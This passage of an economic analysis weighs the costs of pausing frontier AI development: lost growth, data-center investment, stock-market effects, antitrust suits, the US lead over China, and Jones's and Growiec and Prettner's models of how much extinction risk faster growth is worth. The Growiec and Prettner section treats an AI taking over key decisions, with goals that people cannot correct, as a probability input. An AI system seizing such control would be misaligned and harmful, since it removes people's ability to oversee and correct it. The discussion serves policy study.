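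Robots on that scale would not be enough to bring growth to 5 percent. If manual labor accounts for 30 percent of the economy's costs, robots that did a tenth of it for free would raise output by about 3 percent. Spread over three years, that would raise annual growth from 2 percent to 3. Existing models would have to add another two points by making office work more productive. Anthropic's economists estimated a gain close to that, 1.8 points a year from the models then available. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect only about half a point a year, and their forecast includes the effect of any new models. Growth of 5 percent with frozen models is therefore possible, but only if the gains from robots and from office work are both about as large as optimists expect.

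Barnett was confident that robots would not replace a tenth of manual labor by 2030, with or without a pause.

### Which pauses let AI keep spreading

Barnett's more important reply was that limits on chips would hold back robotics too. Collecting real-world data for robots is slow, so developers often train them in simulation, which takes a lot of computing power. He accepted that a chip shortage would slow robotics less than language models, because robotics is limited more by data than by chips.

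In the investor's model, robotics barely slows. The model assumes that an international agency restricts powerful data centers for two years and that spending on AI training falls by 90 percent. Robot makers then face less competition for chips, which partly offsets the harm the restrictions do to them. The disagreement is largely about which policy is assumed, because stopping training frees chips for other uses, while limiting the number of chips makes them scarcer for everyone.

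Users do best when only training stops, as it does at the start of Plan A. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all new training runs stop for a time, and governments probably verify this by checking that data centers do only inference, which means running models that companies have already trained. If companies had been using half their chips for training and cut that by 90 percent, they would have 90 percent more chips for inference. Existing models should then become cheaper to use, at least until companies cut back on building data centers. In the investor's model, revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry falls by 2 percent in the first year of the pause instead of rising by 63 percent, and then grows by 33 percent in the second.

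Cheaper inference might also let existing models do more. *Announcing GATE* introduces Epoch AI's simulation of AI and growth, in which AI can automate more tasks if developers train it with more computing power or if users give it more computing power while it works on a problem. Stopping training would rule out the first method, while a strict cap on chips would limit both.

The price of a fixed level of ability also falls because developers train small models to do what only large ones could do before. They could continue if a law banned only models more capable than today's best. If it banned all new training, as at the start of Plan A, prices would fall only as fast as chips and software became more efficient.

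A cap on chips or data centers is worse for users than a halt to frontier development. Raghuram Rajan, an economist and former governor of India's central bank, favors building data centers more slowly but accepts in Mint that this would raise the cost of using AI. He expects investors to respond by putting less computing power into developing models, which would partly protect users.

The economic cost of a cap depends on how tight it is. In Plan A, governments let the production of chips and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. The investor expects computing power to grow by 63 percent a year without a cap, so on that forecast the limit would make no difference. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario would rather restrict chips heavily but not try to stop companies from finding better algorithms, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. Barnett's objection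 applies fully to that proposal. But another commenter there, who wants the AI companies dissolved, is content for the public to keep using models that are already widespread. Kokotajlo has suggested requiring companies to use, for example, 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research, which would slow development and make AI cheaper to use.

Delaying a release leaves users with existing models, and it frees no chips to run them because the developer keeps training. It may also keep prices up, since companies often have to charge less for an old model once a better one is released. Maya Mikhailov, the chief executive of Savvi AI, suspects that AI companies would profit from slowing down. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, she says they could earn more from models they have already paid to train, and that a slowdown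 would invite regulation of cheaper Chinese and open-weight models (open-weight models are ones anyone can download and run). If regulators restricted those models, customers could pay more for the same ability during a slowdown.

### Uses that need better models

Mikhailov also says that most business customers don't use the most advanced models and won't stop adopting AI for lack of newer ones. But PYMNTS reports in the same article that the top 1 percent of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from businesses. These heavy users have probably come much closer to exhausting what current models can do, but they barely affect the results of surveys that count every firm equally.

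In growth models, the largest gains come from AI that can replace people, which continued use of today's models will not provide. Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* uses the RAND simulation to compare autonomous AI with AI that only assists people. When AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, growth by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher than with assistants alone. Partial replacement adds much less. Sytsma puts the average cost of forgoing autonomous AI until 2045 at 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on people's attitudes to risk. A three-year pause would cost less, because it would delay autonomous AI rather than rule it out for two decades.

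The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives a milder version of the same contrast. In one scenario, AI progress slows but firms still adopt the technology widely, and the economy gains modestly while many workers lose their jobs. In another, progress continues, labor markets adapt, and the economy booms. The scenarios also differ in other ways, such as how secure the AI systems are, so comparing them does not give an estimate of the economic cost of a slowdown.

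Many everyday uses of AI may not need better models. Rajan complains that AI can now tackle famous problems in mathematics, yet his bank has no chatbot that can sort out a transfer of funds. He thinks some banks may soon have vastly better chatbots because Anthropic has set up a joint venture, Ode, that sends its engineers into other companies. If he is right, the banks were short of engineers, and a pause in frontier development would hardly delay their chatbots. But a laboratory that needs predictions no current model can make would have to wait until the pause ended.

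### How fast institutions can change

Some people doubt that faster progress is worth much, because institutions cannot keep up with it. Most groups in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected fairly modest growth even from very capable AI, so they seem to agree that something other than AI's abilities will limit growth.

A 2023 version of the argument held that the economy would need five to ten years to adjust to a model like GPT-3.5. Students take several years to finish a degree, workers change jobs every five to ten years, and large government projects can take a decade. On this view, OpenAI could have released GPT-4 between 2028 and 2033 and people would have benefited just as much, with less unemployment and disruption.

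This argument assumes that society has to adapt to each model before it can use the next. Critics pointed out that firms can skip generations, much as some poor countries went straight to mobile phones without building many landlines. A company that starts using AI in 2026 starts with current models, not those of 2022. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until 2028, that company would have built its systems around a worse model and might have had to rebuild them two years later.

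Slow institutions also mostly delay the cost of a pause rather than remove it. If firms take ten years to turn a new model into higher output, a pause from 2027 to 2030 lowers income mainly from 2037 onward. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the ten-year delay reduces the present value of the loss by about a quarter.

Rajan's case for slowing down depends more on how firms adopt AI than on how much they gain from it. Firms can replace workers with it quickly, or they can take longer to redesign jobs and train people to do more. AI companies want revenue soon, which pushes their customers toward replacement. Rajan would like governments to tax companies' use of AI and give credits for training employees, but few governments have such policies ready. A pause would give them time to prepare, though they might not use it.

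Fast progress can discourage adoption. The commenter who expected so much from robots thought their makers had good reason to wait a year or two before choosing designs for mass production, because better AI would soon learn particular jobs faster. An insurer might also put off redesigning its claims department around a model that will soon be out of date. If frontier development stopped, both would have less reason to wait, and earlier adoption would recover some of the lost growth during the pause. But this works only if firms expect a long pause, since an insurer that expects development to resume in six months might as well keep waiting.

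## Investment, markets and rivals during a slowdown

A slowdown could reduce output long before the lack of better models affected anyone. Companies are building data centers on an enormous scale because they expect AI to keep improving, and they might build less if they expected slower progress. Builders, chip suppliers and shareholders would feel the effects within months.

### How AI investment enters GDP

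Economists can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because the figures for consumption, investment and government spending include goods made abroad. In an example from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by ColoradoBiz, an American store buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, which raises GDP by only about $500. Technology analysts estimate that computer gear accounts for roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center, and much of it comes from Asia. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and imports all the gear, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7.5 billion, so GDP rises by $2.5 billion.

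Imports explain much of the disagreement about how much AI has contributed to American growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to information processing equipment and software, while Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment had contributed "basically zero" over the year, according to Gizmodo. Furman did not deduct imports, and his categories include equipment unrelated to AI. The analyst Joseph Politano accounted for imports and estimated that AI investment contributed 0.2 percentage points of the year's 2.2 percent growth, Tom's Hardware reports.

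AI investment contributed more to US economic growth in 2026. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up spending on software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. They warn that this method rests on strong assumptions about which categories to include. It puts AI's contribution at 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35 percent, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 points off growth.

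Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, reached a similar result for the bank ING. In the year to the second quarter, computers and software accounted for 44 percent of growth before he subtracted imports and 36 percent after. He lowered this to about a third because some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates about half, which Knightley also gets if he uses a broader category of equipment and doesn't subtract imports. A third seems the best figure for 2026.

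A pause would not necessarily reduce growth by a third, because investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose AI spending on American goods and labor equals 2 percent of GDP. A 35 percent rise in a year adds 0.7 points to growth, and a 35 percent fall subtracts the same amount. Level spending adds nothing, although firms are building as much as before. A sharp cut could therefore slow growth by more than the boom had added.

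On the other hand, AI may have displaced other spending. Knightley notes that other business investment fell year on year for six straight quarters through the first quarter of 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, says data centers have squeezed out home building too, though high mortgage rates are at least as likely a cause. If companies built fewer data centers, electricians and power equipment would become available for other projects. The Federal Reserve would also have more room to lower interest rates, which it raised in September for the first time in three years. The shift would take time, and some workers would find it much easier than others.

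### From expected profits to household spending

The investment firm Invesco points out that demand for computing power grows both because models improve and because more people use them. A slowdown in frontier development directly threatens only the first source of growth. Even so, chipmakers and data center builders would have to expect fewer orders, and their share prices, which depend on expected profits, could fall the same day.

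Lower share prices would then make it harder to pay for construction. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta used to finance their data centers with cash from their other businesses. Investors expect the four to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, and the companies increasingly have to borrow or sell shares, according to *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV. They also have almost $2.4 trillion in commitments for expenses such as leases and energy, much of which they would owe even if they no longer wanted the computing power.

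Households would also spend less. Knightley calculates that Americans' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Rich people own most of these assets and spend little of any gain, so he assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar. That comes to about $500 billion over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year (0.44 percent of GDP). His estimate may be too low, because economists usually assume that households spend the extra amount every year that the wealth lasts, which would make it about $500 billion a year, or 1.5 percent of GDP.

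In August, Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) considered what would happen if inflation-adjusted household wealth stopped growing in 2026. A fall of about 7 percent in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to cause this, and economic growth would then be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. The Federal Reserve economists' estimate of AI investment's direct contribution to growth is only slightly larger, so a slowdown could do nearly as much harm through the stock market as through canceled construction.

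A crash might also happen without a slowdown. Capital Economics, a research firm, expects the AI bubble to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 to fall by more than 20 percent by the end of that year, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. If the firm is right, a pause might only bring the crash forward. The cost of the pause would then be the difference in losses between an earlier crash and a later one, which could be small.

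### Lost output and transfers

A fall in share prices can be a transfer from one group of investors to another. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that if AI progress slowed, Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding data centers and collect returns on the ones they have. Their spending would fall while revenue kept rising, and Nvidia, which sells them chips, would lose (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*).

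Analysts expect Nvidia to earn $239 billion on revenue of $410 billion this fiscal year, or about 58 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. At that margin, if Microsoft cancelled a $1 billion order, it might transfer roughly $580 million from Nvidia's shareholders to its own. The other $420 million would have paid for manufacturing, engineers and taxes. Output would fall only to the extent that those workers and factories were left idle.

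Many of those factories are in Asia. In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) say the boom has strongly increased American imports of high-technology equipment. Cutting AI investment would reduce those imports, so American GDP figures would understate the worldwide loss of output.

A slowdown would cause some real short-run losses, such as the work put into data centers that are never finished and the months laid-off technicians spend looking for jobs. People would also go without the services that better AI would have provided, but the earlier estimates already count this loss as forgone growth. Share prices also reflect part of it, so adding the fall in the stock market to the lost income would count that part twice.

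### The sell-off of 14 September

The clearest market reaction to a possible slowdown came after OpenAI's summer pause ended. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. The table shows how markets reacted on Monday, using figures from Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*, Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

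| Shares | Change on 14 September | How a slowdown might affect them |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder | −11% | OpenAI grows more slowly |
| A fund of semiconductor shares | −5.3% | Customers order fewer chips |
| Nvidia | −3% | Customers order fewer chips |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Some members gain, others lose |
| Alphabet and Meta | about +2% in the morning | They can spend less on data centers |
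| ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday | +3% to +4% in the morning | AI takes longer to threaten their software |

Investors had other concerns that day. Oil cost more than $100 a barrel because of fighting in the Middle East, the yield on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5 percent, and traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at about 90 percent. Altman had also just told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which may explain much of SoftBank's fall. But oil and interest rates do not easily explain why software stocks rose while chip stocks fell, so the AI news probably accounts for a good part of that difference.

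We can infer little from the size of the fall about what an actual slowdown would do, because investors were not sure one would happen. Luria said the laboratories were "not actually slowing down" until they announced a moratorium on training. Giuseppe Sette of the firm Reflexivity expected no major slowdown while China was in the race, Asianet Newsable reported. Nobody knows how much the essay raised the chance of a lasting slowdown. If it raised the chance by 10 percentage points, the 5.3 percent fall implies that chipmakers would lose about half their value in such a slowdown, compared with about 18 percent if it raised the chance by 30 points.

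US business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and its information processing equipment component grew at 37.4 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The first official estimate of GDP growth, in BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), was an annual rate of 3.4 percent. The government raised this to 4.3 percent in November, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The second-quarter rate is now 2.2 percent, up from an early estimate of 1.5 percent. The economist James Hamilton cautioned in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that much of the AI spending went on imports and that rising inventories accounted for most of the improvement in GDP growth over the previous quarter.

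These figures suggest that a short halt at one company does not noticeably reduce investment across the economy. They are much weaker evidence about a slowdown by the whole industry, because the quarter ended less than three weeks after Amodei's essay and companies order equipment months in advance.

Spending plans hardly changed either. Shortly after the essay, Invesco found that Anthropic still planned to spend nearly $520 billion on infrastructure. In late October, Alphabet's shares fell steeply after it reported disappointing results and higher capital spending, according to The Ritz Herald's *U.S. Economy Accelerates to 3.4% Growth in Third Quarter* (2026). By then, investors seemed more worried about companies spending too much on AI than about them stopping.

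The effect on revenue is harder to judge. Anthropic reportedly took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter and made its second consecutive quarterly profit, but that was before OpenAI's pause and before Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, thought a pause in developing new models would slow growth only a little, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both companies kept selling their existing models, so a pause of a few weeks should have driven away few customers. A long pause could drive away more if competitors released better models in the meantime.

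### Who gains from a freeze

Smaller AI companies worry that a freeze would protect the leaders. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he says that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says a slowdown that the leaders coordinate privately would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks rivals that were shut out would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

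The technology analyst Dan Ives wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers can use the time to catch up.

How a slowdown affects competition depends on the policy. A law that stopped all training would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind the leaders for as long as it lasted. A ban only on models more capable than today's best would let the institute catch up in about six months, giving customers more companies to choose from. Kokotajlo's Plan A begins with the first rule and later moves to something like the second, so it would protect the leaders at first and then help their competitors. A slowdown by the leaders alone would help competitors from the start.

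Higher prices would mostly transfer money from customers to laboratories. Suppose customers buy 100 units of an AI service at its cost of $1 each, and a freeze lets the seller raise the price by 20 percent. If they then buy 80 units, they pay $16 more for those units, which the laboratory keeps as profit. The economy loses what the other 20 units were worth to customers above their cost, about $2. So the harm to customers could be large even if the loss to the economy is small. This example leaves out the slower innovation that weak competition can cause, which might matter more over a long freeze.

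On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mainly through the executives' public replies to Amodei on 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They also cite the July statement by AI company employees as evidence, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety.

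The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let laboratories have certain safety discussions. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Each may be right about a different part of the plan, since a company can admit outside evaluators without its rivals' consent, but a shared limit on the pace of development requires an agreement.

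American courts have been wary of such agreements even when safety is the reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers had to avoid competitive bidding to protect the public. Amodei's request for a waiver therefore seems prudent. The plaintiffs must show that subscribers lost something, which is difficult because it is not clear that the companies have slowed down.

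### The lead over China

David Sacks, who used to advise President Trump on AI, has said the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". Trump wrote that only China was happy about Amodei's proposal. Both men assume that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed if American ones slowed down, so each month of delay would shorten the lead by a month.

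In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that China was about six to seven months behind the United States in AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American work. Chinese developers save time and money by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They can also copy methods that others have proved, buy specialized training data once it becomes cheap, and sometimes use stolen secrets. ChinaTalk adds that the true gap may be two months larger because American companies often keep their best models private for months.

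The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that China's use of distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much limits on computing power would shorten the American lead. A sixteenfold advantage amounts to four doublings, and each would be worth a little over three months. US laboratories would lose about half of their present lead if they gave up half their computing power, and nearly all of it if they gave up three-quarters, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits of this kind would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

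Delaying releases would cost less. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait about six more months to learn from it. In ChinaTalk's view, the true gap between American and Chinese models would stay about the same and might even widen. American laboratories would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese companies.

Recent events suggest that Chinese companies depend heavily on American technology. The Chinese developer Z.AI has missed its November target for its next flagship model, partly because distillation has become harder, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an anonymously sourced Reuters report in The Business Times. Its competitor Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.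 A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts that access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months.

If American companies prevented distillation, their lead should grow, leaving more room for a slowdown. But delaying the release of American models would then do less to hold back Chinese developers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore call for estimates of how large the gap would be during a slowdown, which separate Chinese developers' own abilities from what they take from American work.

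ChinaTalk's conclusions do not apply to a complete halt by the United States alone. Chinese developers could keep learning from the best American models until they caught up, then continue at their own pace. The United States might well lose its lead if it halted for a year or more.

More caution might not reassure people who share Sacks's view. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the US would have to be to slow down safely. Nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China leads people to believe selective evidence that it is catching up, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down, however large the US lead.

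For now, sales lost to Chinese rivals would be small compared with the US economy. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If Chinese companies took all of Anthropic's customers, the United States would lose revenue equal to about 0.15 percent of GDP, and the customers would still have AI. The loss would be far larger if AI came to do most of the economy's work and a Chinese company owned it. Most people who fear losing the lead worry about military power, which GDP does not measure.

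## How much existential risk growth is worth

GDP does not measure the value of staying alive, so it can't show whether faster growth is worth a risk of extinction. To compare growth with that risk, economists apply the value of a statistical life-year to the deaths of everyone alive.

### A year of life in years of consumption

Charles Jones, who also made the weak-links argument, set out the best-known comparison in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. He starts from a common US estimate that a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million. If that person has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

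He then gives each year of life a number of points, which economists call utility:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), if γ > 1

Here c is a person's consumption, measured so that today's American average is 1, and γ is the curvature of the utility function. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life at today's income better than death. For a year of life to be worth six years of consumption, ū must be 6 if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility) and 7 if γ is 2.

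Today's average American gets 6 points of utility a year whether utility is logarithmic or has a curvature of 2. With logarithmic utility, someone ten times as rich gets 8.3 points, someone a thousand times as rich gets 12.9, and there is no maximum. With a curvature of 2, the same two people get 6.9 and 6.999 points, and nobody can reach 7. Americans would then have a lot to lose and very little to gain from a gamble with their lives. In slides from November, Jones (2025) writes that people need more years to enjoy their high living standards, not a fourth flat-screen television.

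### How much risk Jones's model allows

In the first version of the model, people can run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. They should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, when the expected loss from the risk equals the gain from another year of growth. With logarithmic utility, they stop after 40 years, having accepted a one in three chance of extinction, and are 55 times as rich if they survive. With a utility curvature of 2, they stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction, and are 57 percent richer if they survive.

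If the yearly existential risk is 2 percent, society should never start developing advanced AI. A 2 percent chance of losing something worth six years of consumption is an expected loss of 12 percent of a year's consumption, while growth adds only 10 percent. Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up", so the main lesson is how sharply the answer changes with them.

This version overstates the case for AI because the economy doesn't grow at all when the AI is off. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and let the risk accumulate over time. With nearly logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the optimal length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

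In Jones's second version, people decide once whether to adopt AI permanently. If they do, they face a single, immediate risk of extinction, and if they survive, they enjoy faster growth forever. The table shows the highest risk they should accept, assuming that consumption grows 2 percent a year without AI and 1 percent of people die each year.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
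|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, but an extra year of life does not. If the value of extra income falls quickly (a curvature of 2 or 3), even infinite wealth justifies only a small existential risk, while halving the death rate justifies a large one. Jones gives later years 1 percent less weight each year, and deaths reduce the value of the future by another 1 percent a year, for a total of 2 percent. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5 percent, which makes the future a third more valuable. That gain alone justifies a 25 percent existential risk.

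Jones reasons that people care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. He acknowledges that many people would consider a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. If they are right, all the thresholds in the table are too high. The two columns with fewer deaths also assume that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200 as soon as people adopt AI, with no wait for clinical trials.

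### A worked example

The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that consumption would grow 10 percent a year forever with AI and 2 percent without it, that the discount rate is 3 percent, and that the death rate doesn't change. If r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate, the total value of a person's future, in points, is:

Logarithmic utility: 6/r + g/r²

Curvature of 2: 7/r − 1/(r + g)

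With logarithmic utility, the future is worth 222 points at 2 percent growth and 311 at 10 percent. A gamble on AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 311 exceeds 222, so the break-even risk is 1 − 222/311, or about 29 percent. With a curvature of 2, the two futures are worth 213.3 and 225.6 points, and the break-even risk is about 5.5 percent. At that curvature, infinite growth would be worth 233.3 points, so the break-even risk would be about 9 percent.

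These results depend on the value of life as well as on curvature. The US health department's highest figure for a life-year, $1.5 million, is about 27 times what an average American now consumes in a year. At that value, the break-even risk would fall to 9 percent with logarithmic utility and 1.3 percent with a curvature of 2.

### What a one-year delay has to achieve

The break-even risk applies to the choice between building advanced AI and giving it up forever. A pause sacrifices much less. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for one more year before rising to 10 percent. With logarithmic utility, the value of the future falls from 311.1 to 308.5 points, or by 0.84 percent. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.84 percentage points. With a curvature of 2, the threshold is only about 0.27 percentage points.

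Both figures assume that the initial chance of extinction is small. If it is large, a smaller reduction in risk could justify the delay, because the delay also gives everyone a safe year before they face the danger. With an initial risk of 10 percent and logarithmic utility, the required reduction is about 0.59 percentage points.

The table repeats both calculations for the growth rates used in earlier examples.

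| Growth with AI | Break-even risk, logarithmic | Break-even risk, curvature 2 | Reduction a one-year delay must achieve, logarithmic | Reduction a one-year delay must achieve, curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 11% | 3.0% | 0.33 points | 0.15 points |
| 10% | 29% | 5.5% | 0.84 points | 0.27 points |
| 30% | 58% | 7.4% | 1.7 points | 0.36 points |

Someone can therefore believe that AI is well worth a 5 percent chance of extinction and still want to wait a year if waiting would cut the chance to 4 percent. Jones briefly makes a similar point at the end of his paper. If safety work can lower the risk, it may be best to delay AI until no further reduction is possible, and only then apply calculations like his.

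Comparisons between rows of the table need to account for differences in danger. Jones notes that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same circumstances where it would greatly raise living standards. A person who expects AI to add only 2.5 points to growth probably has a fairly limited technology in mind and should expect less danger from it.

Delay is harder to justify if AI would also improve medicine. On Jones's assumptions, if AI would immediately halve the death rate, the reduction in existential risk needed to justify a one-year delay rises from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points with a utility curvature of 2, and from 0.7 to 1.1 points with logarithmic utility. These are upper estimates, because few treatments would reach patients as soon as AI made them possible. But they show that lost health is a much stronger objection to a pause than lost income, at least for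 people who are already financially comfortable.

### Growiec and Prettner's 0.28 percent

In their paper of April 2026, Growiec and Prettner find that people should accept far less risk than Jones's results suggest. They divide the future according to four uncertain events. AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task may or may not arrive. If it arrives, it may take over the most important decisions. If it takes over, its goals may conflict with human wellbeing from the start. If its goals are good at first, they may go wrong later, and people may be unable to correct them. Calling the probabilities of these events p₁ to p₄, the chance of catastrophe is:

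p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

If each probability is one half, the result is 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner believe that explosive growth can happen only after an AI takeover, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow it down. In their model, growth cannot reach 30 percent while humans stay in charge.

In the main case, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, curvature is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. (This is misprinted as 0.0028 percent in one passage.) With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, the threshold is 45 percent. With a curvature of 2, it is about 0.001 percent.

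They also consider dangers that arrive later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner in their main case would accept it only if people had at least 196 years left. With logarithmic utility, 42 years of very fast growth would be enough. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, the planner in the main case would never accept AI.

Growiec and Prettner attribute their low threshold to realistic risk aversion, but it depends at least as much on how they value life. They assign zero utility to life at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. With a utility curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People choosing between safer and better-paid jobs don't behave as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption. Using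 Jones's value of six and leaving the rest of their main case unchanged raises the threshold from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

The same paper estimates how much consumption humanity should give up to remove the danger. For this estimate, Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility, which in their model makes a year of life worth a more ordinary 11 years of consumption. They find that people should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year forever to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, assuming 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate. At every growth and discount rate the paper tests, people should give up at least 10 percent a year to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and a further 1 percent chance 50 years later.

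Growiec and Prettner say that this last result holds even for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01 percent. This is misleading because the 10 percent payment assumes that an AI takeover is certain, while their own illustration of LeCun's view gives it a 0.5 percent chance. Using 0.5 percent lowers the payment at 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate from about 25 percent of consumption to about 0.14 percent. That would still be a lot of money, but paying it would not require anyone to change how they live.

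### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans faced about a 0.3 percent risk of death and gave up about 4 percent of GDP by staying home. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Many AI experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large as the danger from Covid was.

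How much of this money people should spend depends on what it would achieve. Jones's central case assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With a curvature of 2, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The 15.8 percent figure is based only on the benefit to people alive today. If future generations count as much as one extra population of today's size, the best spending level rises to 29.5 percent of GDP.

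Jones then tried 10 million combinations of assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1 percent of GDP a year. In about 65 percent of the combinations, it was at least 1 percent, the figure he emphasizes in the published chapter. In a third of them, it was zero, because the danger was small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, the best amount would be zero if spending were a fifth as effective as in the central case.

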